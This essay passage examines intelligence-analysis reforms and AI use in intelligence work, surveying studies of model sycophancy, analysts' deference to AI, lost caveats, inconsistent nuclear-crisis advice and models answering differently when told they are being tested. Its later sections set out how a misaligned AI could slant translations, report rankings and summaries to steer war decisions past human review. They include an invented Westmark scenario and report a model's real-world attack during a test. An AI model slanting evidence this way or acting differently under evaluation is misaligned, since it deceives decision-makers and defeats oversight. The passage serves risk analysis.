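An enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, is harder to reconcile with the estimate. Western leaders revealed it in September 2009. The agencies had judged in 2007 that Iran probably had not restarted covert enrichment by the middle of that year. But satellite images that the IAEA studied showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said it chose the site for enrichment only in the second half of 2007. If that is true, the agencies' judgment was correct, though only by a few months, but if Iran was already building an enrichment plant there in 2006, they were wrong about covert enrichment, which their footnote counted as part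 of the weapons program.

### Testing the analysts' techniques

Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternatives but does not specify a method. The best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst puts the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst ignores items that fit every explanation and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. An analyst using ACH on the aluminum tubes would have ignored the alloy, because it suited both rockets and centrifuges, and counted the tubes' match with Iraq's rocket as evidence against centrifuges.

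Sorting evidence into "consistent" and "inconsistent" loses information. Suppose a report is 90 percent likely if a country plans to attack and 60 percent likely if it does not. An analyst might mark it as consistent with both and ignore it, although its likelihood ratio is 1.5. Five such independent reports would multiply the odds of a planned attack by more than seven.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They had to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, and the researchers could calculate the right answer from the size of each tribe and how common various traits were among its members, which the analysts were also told. Analysts who had just trained in ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly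 less accurate than those of colleagues who used no set method. Simple statistics helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61 percent.

*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written reasoning of 50 analysts. Those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias toward a favored explanation was mixed. The two papers appear to describe the same analysts, so their findings should not count as two separate failures of the method.

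Other experiments also cast doubt on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 professionals to assess evidence about the cause of an explosion on a US battleship. A procedure based on ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. Whitesmith (2019) tested a version of ACH that British agencies teach and found that it did not significantly reduce the share of people who showed this bias.

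These were small studies, and the tribes exercise gave analysts the possible answers in advance. ACH might be more useful when analysts would otherwise not think of the right explanation. But in the dispute over the tubes, CIA analysts knew about the rocket explanation and dismissed it as a cover story. They could have filled in an ACH table and marked the matching dimensions as consistent with centrifuges too.

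Training in probability has better evidence behind it. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence agencies funded, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that over four years the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. But the volunteers received prompt scores on questions with clear answers, and analysts studying a secret weapons program rarely get such feedback.

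The government has mostly checked whether analysts follow the standards. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2023) found that three military intelligence centers ran the reviews that Directive 203 requires. One was the Army center that had wrongly called the Iraqi tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. Running the reviews does not show that a center's judgments have improved. A commentary in The Cipher Brief warns that the standards could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise" and compares the rules for endnotes to a publisher's style manual.

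### How readers understand "likely"

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, discovered by accident that his colleagues meant different odds by the same phrase. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." When an official asked what this meant, Kent said he thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

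A published list of definitions does little to solve this. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public to interpret statements that used the words in Directive 203. With no guidance, their interpretations fell within the official range 32 percent of the time. Letting them click through to the table, or point at a word to see the numbers, did not help much. When the numbers appeared in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)," the figure rose to 66 percent. Senior officials may know the definitions better, but an official who reads only a summary has the same difficulty. Directive 203 requires analysts to use the words but not to print the numbers beside them.

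Precise probabilities might also be more accurate than broad categories. Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts from the same tournaments and rounded them to match the categories intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell the most.

The 2007 estimate placed its probability words on a scale without numbers. It also mixed probability with confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence. For example, the agencies wrote that they had "low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some bomb material. They meant that the import was more likely than not but that their evidence was poor. A reader could think they meant that the import was unlikely. Directive 203 now forbids analysts from combining the two in one sentence.

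Hadley proposed a chart in which the size of each slice would show how much a question mattered and its markings would show how much the agencies knew about it. Enrichment would have had a bigger slice than weapon design. Someone would still have to decide how much each question mattered, which is partly a policy judgment.

### What one estimate can prove

The 2007 estimate shows that the agencies could reverse a confident judgment about a hostile country's weapons, even when the reversal embarrassed the president. It is much weaker evidence that the reforms made them more accurate. The same council wrote the June draft under much the same rules, and without the new intelligence the draft would have repeated the 2005 judgment. The new standards did not produce that intelligence, though they may have helped analysts recognize it as good evidence.

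Even a clear success would say little by itself. Suppose that agencies without the reforms would get 60 percent of such questions right, and that effective reforms would raise this to 80 percent. Someone who starts with even odds that the reforms work, and sees one correct estimate, should move to:

1/1 × 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, or about 57 percent

If the agencies got 16 out of 20 such questions right, the probability would rise to about 86 percent. Estimates on whether a country has secret weapons are too rare, and too slow to verify, for anyone to collect 20 comparable cases soon.

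Researchers can score more routine judgments. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate, though the analysts tended to express less certainty than their record justified. They did not compare these with forecasts made before a reform, so the study does not show what made the analysts accurate. ODNI already grades hundreds of finished assessments a year against Directive 203. If it also counted how often events that analysts call "likely" happen, it could learn whether the assessments with the best grades are also the most accurate.

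## Errors AI systems make as analysts

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has announced AI "coworkers" that would do some of the checking human reviewers do now. Defense One reported that the systems would compare analysts' drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, edit them for clarity and flag trends for people to review. AI systems also make errors, many of which resemble the human errors that led to past false alarms and failed estimates.

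### What the agencies use AI for

The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. One of its tools, OSIRIS, runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write text and answer questions from huge amounts of text. OSIRIS summarizes news and other public material, and specialists can question it through a chatbot. The CIA shares it widely with other US agencies. The Aspen Institute (2024) reported that OSIRIS helped specialists make sense of the material but did not write analytic products.

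The NSA uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages. Analysts can then sort through millions of intercepts and concentrate on the few that matter, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The foreword of CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) said that AI was already familiar to Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, and to the British officials who write assessments. It warned that without AI they risked "drowning in data."

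Ellis expects that within a decade CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time instead of one after another. That would be faster but would give analysts less time to stop a bad report before it reached a leader.

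CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that "we can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," according to the prepared text in the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026). He promised to "course correct as we go" and said that "only people can decide which path to follow," but he did not say how often the CIA's tools make mistakes. Correcting course depends on noticing mistakes in time, and the CIA did not tell its stations that Curveball appeared to be a fabricator until 14 months after the invasion of Iraq.

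The September 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence* contains arguments for both speed and caution. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that the agencies could become obsolete if they do not change. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or withhold judgment. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely produce an immediate error, so managers may not notice them. If intelligence is delegation, as Martin puts it, an analyst who uses AI delegates part of the work again, putting the leader a step further from the evidence.

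### Finding what the questioner wants

The experiments on these errors used hospital prices, medical exams and invented crises, not real intelligence reports. They measured what AI models and their users did, and none showed that a model intended to mislead anyone.

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether a model's conclusions change when the user wants a particular answer. They invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. In the data, mergers gradually raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others, so the average increase was about 4 percent by the end. A standard analysis of the whole period would find about 2 percent, because it includes the months before prices had fully risen.

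The researchers gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt asked the model to "determine" the effect of mergers on prices. A second said the user wanted to "show" that hospitals raised prices, and a third said the user wanted to show that they did not. The models produced 2,160 analyses, including analyses of a version that relabeled the hospitals as shops.

The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often changed their answers most under pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to see no increase. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can use more methods of analysis, which gives it more ways to reach the answer the user wants. Training may add to the problem, because companies train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer answers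 that agree with them.

The researchers measured stability by dividing the change in a model's estimate by its original estimate, which may explain part of this pattern. Accurate models gave small estimates because the true effect was small, and the same change makes a small estimate look less stable than a large one. A model that went from 2 percent to 1 percent would look less stable than one that went from 15 percent to 12 percent, although the second estimate moved three times as far. However, the best models also lost the most on a separate nine-point score for methods and results, although they had more points to lose.

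One could also object that a user who asks a model to "show" something is asking for advocacy. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present the findings favorably without changing the estimate. A reader who receives only the estimate would not know what the user had asked for.

An official who asked an AI model to show that another country was preparing to attack would repeat the mistake of RYaN, the Soviet project that asked its officers only for signs of war. The Pentagon's 2002 memo "Making the Case," on Iraq and al-Qaeda, had a similar fault. The CIA looked for the same links but still called the relationship murky.

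Allen and Peterson did not test human analysts, so they cannot say whether people would have resisted the pressure better. People sometimes disagree even without such pressure. In a 2018 study that they cite, 29 teams of researchers analyzed the same data to answer the same question. One team estimated that the factor under study slightly lowered the odds of an outcome, while another estimated that it nearly tripled them.

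### Analysts who adopt the machine's view

An agency might accept these errors if its analysts could catch them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch such errors on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The 162 participants said they had medical training or clinical experience. Each answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change the answer.

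Accuracy rose from 45.7 percent to 57.5 percent. But on average across the models, participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 2.8 percent of trials. The rate ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6 percent with a small experimental model. In one case, a participant had correctly decided that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because the patient could hear well. The participant changed the answer after the AI mentioned that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

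Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3 percent of the time when the model's own answer was wrong, and 5.6 percent of the time when it was right. False statements don't explain all of these errors, and Cheng and colleagues also blame the way models present information, for example by stressing a frightening possibility. In 58.9 percent of the written explanations they classified, participants had deferred to the AI as an expert or reliable source.

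The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some participants may have changed their minds just because they had a second chance. This could help explain why those who started with a wrong answer sometimes switched to the right one even when the model was wrong. Participants had trouble judging when to copy the models' answers, but they did not rely on AI too much overall. The models were right in 65 percent of trials, so participants would have scored higher by always copying them.

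Intelligence analysts often have to choose between several reasonable interpretations. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this kind of choice in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. One decision, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, the researchers randomly picked one of two defensible options for the agent to favor, without telling the analysts.

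On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which may have been due to chance. But its preferences about method correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, so it could influence the conclusion without arguing for it directly. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

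Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no mistake by following the AI agent, but a reader would assume they had come up with their reasons themselves. Curveball's reports had a similar problem when other agencies passed on his claims without making clear how much depended on him. Here the analysts themselves may not have known where their reasons came from, since more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

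### Lost caveats and confident translations

Many of the doubts about Iraq were lost when human officials summarized the intelligence, and summarizing is among the most common uses of AI. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models they tested made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim.

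One typical change in AI summaries of scientific studies was to say that a treatment works when the original said only that it worked in a particular study. The CIA's 2002 white paper on Iraq similarly dropped the words "We judge that." The comparison suggests that a summary can lose caveats even if nobody wants to deceive the reader, though scientific summaries differ from intelligence estimates and newer models may do better.

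AI translation could hide doubts in the same way. A translation program that gives one fluent sentence picks a meaning for the reader, as the translators at Phu Bai did with *hanh quan* in 1964. It could list the alternatives if asked or designed to, but a busy reader has little reason to ask if the English seems clear. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, recommends AI for translation but warns that analysts may give its assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. None of these experiments tested the translation of intercepts, so how often AI makes this error is unknown.

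### Advice in a nuclear crisis

AI advice can also change when the evidence does not. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had international relations experts write 151 scenarios. About half were about whether to escalate a crisis, and in these the model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to the scenario. They gave each version to each of eight models five times and collected 380,560 responses.

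The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of their responses to the escalation scenarios, and recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. But a model often gave different advice when it received the same prompt again.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
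| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

On average, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness, so some variation was expected, but an official who asked only once would not see the variation. Sherman Kent likewise learned how much his colleagues disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant only by asking each of them. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its responses.

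The researchers also added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five models. A threat to a country's survival is a relevant fact, so a change in advice is not necessarily an error. But officials who describe every crisis in those terms could get more aggressive advice from some models.

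The order of the options had little effect in the escalation scenarios. It mattered more in questions about arms control, where Llama chose the second of two options 65 percent of the time. The researchers shuffled the options, so this did not distort their averages, but most users would ask a question with the options in only one order.

The country a model was advising made a larger difference. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and about a quarter of the written explanations for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Jensen and others found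 models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The earlier study used different models and covered more than nuclear weapons, but its results are still a reason not to assume that a pattern in one test will appear in another.

The nuclear benchmark has no correct answers and no human results for comparison, so it cannot show that the models give worse advice than experts. The multiple-choice format also left out some advice the models might have given. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation scenarios, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions.

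Elbaum and Panter think users can control escalation with simple changes. They repeated a 2024 wargame in which AI models played eight countries over 14 simulated days. In the original, all five models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Elbaum and Panter used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version of the game ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
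| None | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user with no technical training can make this model much less aggressive with a short instruction. But they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so the less aggressive model does not necessarily give better advice. A country that backed down from a real threat would also get a low aggression score. A different instruction could presumably make a model more warlike. Like the hospital experiment, the wargame shows that a model's conclusions can depend on what the user seems to want.

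### Different answers during a test

An agency would normally test a model before relying on it, but the test may change the model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the 32 scenarios, the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were each either high or low. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

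The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score went from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, and there was no clear sign that civilian deaths counted for more.

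Chupilkin writes that this does not establish deception. A model might treat the sentence as an instruction to emphasize human values, just as a person might answer an ethics exam differently from a military planning exercise. The sentence was also unusually blunt, and real tests may give subtler clues. The result still matters to an agency that buys a model for its restrained answers in a safety test, because the model may answer differently in daily use.

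People also change what they present to suit whoever is judging it, as the Pentagon staff did when they left out their criticism of the agencies in briefing the CIA director. The staff knew they were changing the briefing, but Chupilkin's experiment cannot show whether anything comparable happened inside the models.

### Where AI does better

AI does some analytic work better than people. In the medical experiment, five of the eight models answered more than 80 percent of their questions correctly, while the participants got 45.7 percent right on their own. The participants were online volunteers, and specialists might have done better.

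AI has caught up with professional forecasters. According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on another set of questions, from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

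These results suggest that AI can combine evidence well, whereas the volunteers in Zlotnick's crisis experiments did so too cautiously. But forecasting contests use questions that organizers can settle fairly soon, and contestants can usually find useful public information. Intelligence analysts often work with a few secret reports, some of which an adversary may have planted. An AI system that weighs honest evidence correctly might still accept a fabricator's claims.

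Speed could have helped in several of the historical cases. In August 1964 NSA took days to gather and translate the Gulf of Tonkin intercepts. A modern system could have translated them within minutes and might have detected that the supposed battle report was two separate messages. In the aluminum tubes dispute, it could have searched old inspection reports for Iraqi rockets with the same dimensions, but someone would have had to give it access to those records and ask the right question. Energy Department analysts did find the rocket, but the CIA dismissed it as a cover story.

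### One model, many analysts

If several agencies use the same model, their errors may be correlated, meaning that they tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that the odds of an attack are 1 to 10. Suppose also that a model interprets an intercept as an attack order 80 percent of the time if an attack is coming and 10 percent of the time if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 8. Three agencies all report an attack order:

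three models with unrelated errors: 1/10 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 51.2, or about 98 percent

one model whose errors all three share: 1/10 × 8 = 0.8, or about 44 percent

A leader who does not know that the agencies used the same model could therefore be almost certain that an attack is coming when its probability is slightly below 50%. This is false corroboration, as with the foreign services that all vouched for Curveball. With AI, the agencies might draw on separate sources of evidence and share only the error in interpreting it.

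Five answers from one model to the same question may vary enough to look like the opinions of five analysts. Averaging them reduces the random variation but leaves any error that the model makes consistently.

Using different models helps more, and Pfaff recommends it to keep analysts from converging on the same conclusions. The CIA is also looking for several suppliers, though for another reason. Ellis said the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers on escalation, so consulting a second model would often have revealed a disagreement. But models from different companies can still share a weakness. All 20 of Chupilkin's models became less willing to start a war when given the same extra sentence.

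Human analysts who use the same AI may also become less independent of one another. In the Anthropic experiment, analysts chose the agent's option on questions of method 86 percent of the time. If two analysts work separately with agents that favor the same option, they will make the same choice about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), compared with 50 percent if each tossed a coin. Since few would mention the agent, their manager would probably mistake their agreement for two independent judgments.

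In 1964 the Marines at Phu Bai and the Navy analysts at San Miguel interpreted the same message differently, and the discrepancy later helped show that the warning of an attack had been wrong. If both stations had used the same AI translation model, they would probably have reported the same translation, and there might have been no second reading to compare it with.

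## How a misaligned AI could exploit the same weaknesses

The AI errors in these experiments appear to have been accidental. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could make the same kinds of error on purpose to further those aims. Readers would struggle to tell the difference, since a deliberately slanted translation looks much like a careless one.

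In a February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called this danger "decision sabotage," in which a model would use its influence over what important officials read to steer government actions toward its own ends. The company thought governments accounted for most of the risk outside AI developers' own use of such models. Anthropic (2025), a pilot report on an earlier model, had already listed decision sabotage among nine routes to catastrophe.

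### The argument in four premises

1. The output of AI systems reaches people who decide on war.
2. A system with an aim of its own could slant that output without going beyond the range of ordinary error.
3. The weaknesses that let human errors through would let the slanted output through too.
4. The slanted output could change a decision.

Even if the system had an aim that a war, or avoiding one, would serve, all four steps would still have to happen in the same crisis. If each step independently had a 50% chance, all four would happen in one crisis in 16.

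AI output is already getting closer to decision-makers. The CIA expects its AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, described government users as "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus." Klein was talking about surveillance, but leaders also depend on some of the same agencies when making decisions about war.

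A system could slant its output without writing anything false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a paper on deception by language models, raises the possibility that a model advising on policy would stress some data and play down the rest. Such slanting could pass for ordinary error when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in 1964, when one North Vietnamese message had two defensible translations.

### What people did and what an AI could do

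People exposed the following weaknesses without forging a document.

| Weakness | What people did | What an AI in the same position could do | Existing check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | An NSA officer used 6 of 59 relevant reports in a chronology of August 4, 1964 | Put reports that point one way at the top of an analyst's queue | Another agency reads the full file |
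| A favored translation | Marines chose "military operations" for a phrase that could mean a voyage | Give one of two valid meanings and omit the other | A second linguist reads the original |
| Repeated claims that look independent | US officials cited four sources on Iraq's germ trucks, though Curveball supplied almost all the reports | List several reports without noting their common origin | Source descriptions under Directive 206 |
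| Doubts dropped from summaries | The CIA cut "We judge that" from its public paper on Iraq | Leave out caveats and dissents to save space | Agencies compare the summary with the full estimate |
| One-sided questions | KGB headquarters asked its stations for signs of an attack | Answer a leading question with only the evidence that fits it | Directive 203's rule that analysts assess alternatives |
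| Contrary evidence explained away | CIA analysts called the rocket explanation for Iraq's tubes a cover story | Suggest plausible reasons to discount unwelcome evidence | Outside specialists review the argument |

The historical errors came from many people in different offices, who sometimes contradicted each other. If one AI system translated the intercepts, sorted the reports and drafted the summary, it could slant every step toward the same conclusion.

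### A night in Westmark

In this invented example, Norland has moved its Third Army to a river on its border with Westmark. Westmark's prime minister has until morning to decide whether to bomb the army before it can cross. The country's intelligence service uses a single AI system to translate intercepts, choose reports for analysts and draft the prime minister's summary. At the start of the night, the odds of an attack are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent.

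The analysts receive three pieces of evidence. The first is an intercepted order with a verb that can mean "reach" or "cross" the river. If the system's translation gave both meanings, they would assign the order a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning it is 1.5 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. The system gives only "cross," so they assign a ratio of 3.

Three reports of bridging equipment near the river arrive next, each twice as likely if an attack is coming. All three come from the same truck driver, so they should count as one, but the system lists them separately. Finally, an agent reports that Norland's military hospitals have let their staff go on leave, which is four times as likely if no attack is coming. The system gives this report a low priority, and no analyst opens it before morning.

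| | Fair account | Slanted account |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Intercepted order | × 1.5 | × 3 |
| Bridging equipment | × 2 | × 2 × 2 × 2 |
| Hospital leave | × 0.25 | Omitted |
| Final odds | 0.075 (about 7%) | 2.4 (about 71%) |

Every document in the file is genuine. The analysts write that an attack is "likely" but that they have few sources. The system's summary begins "Norland is preparing to attack" and does not mention how few sources they have.

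Catching only one of the errors would leave the estimated probability of an attack far too high. If only the translation were corrected, it would be 55 percent. If someone noticed only that the three reports had one source, or found only the hospital report, it would be 38 percent, which is more than five times the fair estimate. A system with the opposite aim could hide a real attack in much the same way, by choosing "reach" and burying the reports of bridging equipment.

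An inquiry would later find an ambiguous verb, a source that analysts had counted three times and a report that nobody had opened. Investigators found similar mistakes in the Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq cases and mostly blamed them on haste or shared assumptions. They might well reach the same conclusion again, even if an AI had slanted the intelligence deliberately. If three accidental errors were each equally likely to favor war or peace, all three would favor war one time in eight. A consistent slant would be much easier to see in a year's work, where investigators could check hundreds of ambiguous phrases.

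### Human review and rival agencies

Westmark's service gave its AI system an unusual amount of control. In a more careful agency, analysts and their managers would review the system's work, and other agencies could object. In the historical cases, someone noticed most of the important errors, as Energy Department specialists did with the Iraqi tubes and Margaret Henoch did with Curveball. Someone would probably question a slanted AI report as well.

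But these skeptics had little influence, though they were right, and Henoch's argument even led to a memo in Curveball's defense. Human review makes it likely that someone will notice a mistake, but the decision-maker may never hear about it.

Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts suggested that reviewers may also notice less when they work with an AI system. An analyst who sees only the reports a system has selected is unlikely to notice that one is missing. Rival agencies have a better chance, provided they can see the raw reports and use a different system to sort them.

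Anthropic had limited ability to monitor how other organizations used its models, and it considered this monitoring a weak safeguard against decision sabotage. It gave more weight to governments' caution about new technology. It also wrote that credible evidence that a major government relied heavily on any language model for high-stakes decisions would cast doubt on its assessment. Using a model to help draft key judgments is a step toward such reliance, though it falls short of it if analysts make the decisions.

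*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, compares a misaligned model inside a government agency to a disloyal employee. It recommends adapting the continuous evaluation and monitoring that agencies already use for insiders. The comparison is useful, but the CIA exposed Curveball by looking into his past. An AI system has no comparable personal history, so investigators have to rely on its developer's records and on tests of its behavior.

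### Whether current models have such aims

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed model has a goal that would lead it to slant intelligence about war. In February, Anthropic reported that it found no coherent goals of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6. The company thought this was "largely sufficient to rule out risk," because decision sabotage would require frequent actions in many settings.

Someone might plausibly shift a government's policy that way over several years, but in a crisis it may take fewer steps. In 1964 a single faulty translation removed Admiral Sharp's doubts about a reported attack within an afternoon. It convinced him partly because he had already heard other reports of the attack, so one slanted document on its own would usually achieve less.

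Finding no hidden aim in a model is reassuring only if the tests would have revealed one. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that models without one always pass. If the tests miss one hidden aim in five, a pass lowers the probability to about 1 percent. If they miss four in five, it falls only to about 4 percent. American listeners in 1964 could compare the radio silence with the radio traffic during a real attack, but evaluators have no confirmed case of a deployed model with a hidden aim to compare their results with.

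METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible." But it noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The lack of major incidents is weaker evidence about decision sabotage, because people might never notice that a summary was slanted.

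Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered more capable models, including Claude Mythos 5. The company called it "very unlikely" that these models had severe, pervasive misalignment it did not know about. It also judged them unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, but acknowledged that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed.

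METR published its assessment of these claims in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their judgment rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

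Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

A model's limited capabilities are less reassuring about decision sabotage than about some other dangers, such as the model copying itself to outside computers and running there undetected. Models already drop caveats from summaries by accident, so dropping them on purpose would take little extra skill. Consistently slanting summaries for many readers without arousing suspicion would be considerably harder.

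In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

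The attack happened during a hacking task the testers had assigned, so it is poor evidence that Mythos 5 had a lasting aim of its own. It does show that a model's explanation of its behavior can be unreliable. An analyst who asks an AI system why it chose "cross" over "reach" could get a sensible answer that had little to do with the choice.

Laboratory evidence of hidden goals is also limited. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) reviews research on scheming, in which a model hides its undesired goals or abilities from the people overseeing it. In several experiments, researchers gave the model the undesired goal. Evidence of scheming by models that had not been given such a goal was still preliminary.

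Models increasingly recognize tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. In 43 percent of transcripts, Anthropic's own audit found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The forum writer cheema complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company had barely estimated how this changed the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how far the clean results would carry over to an intelligence agency.

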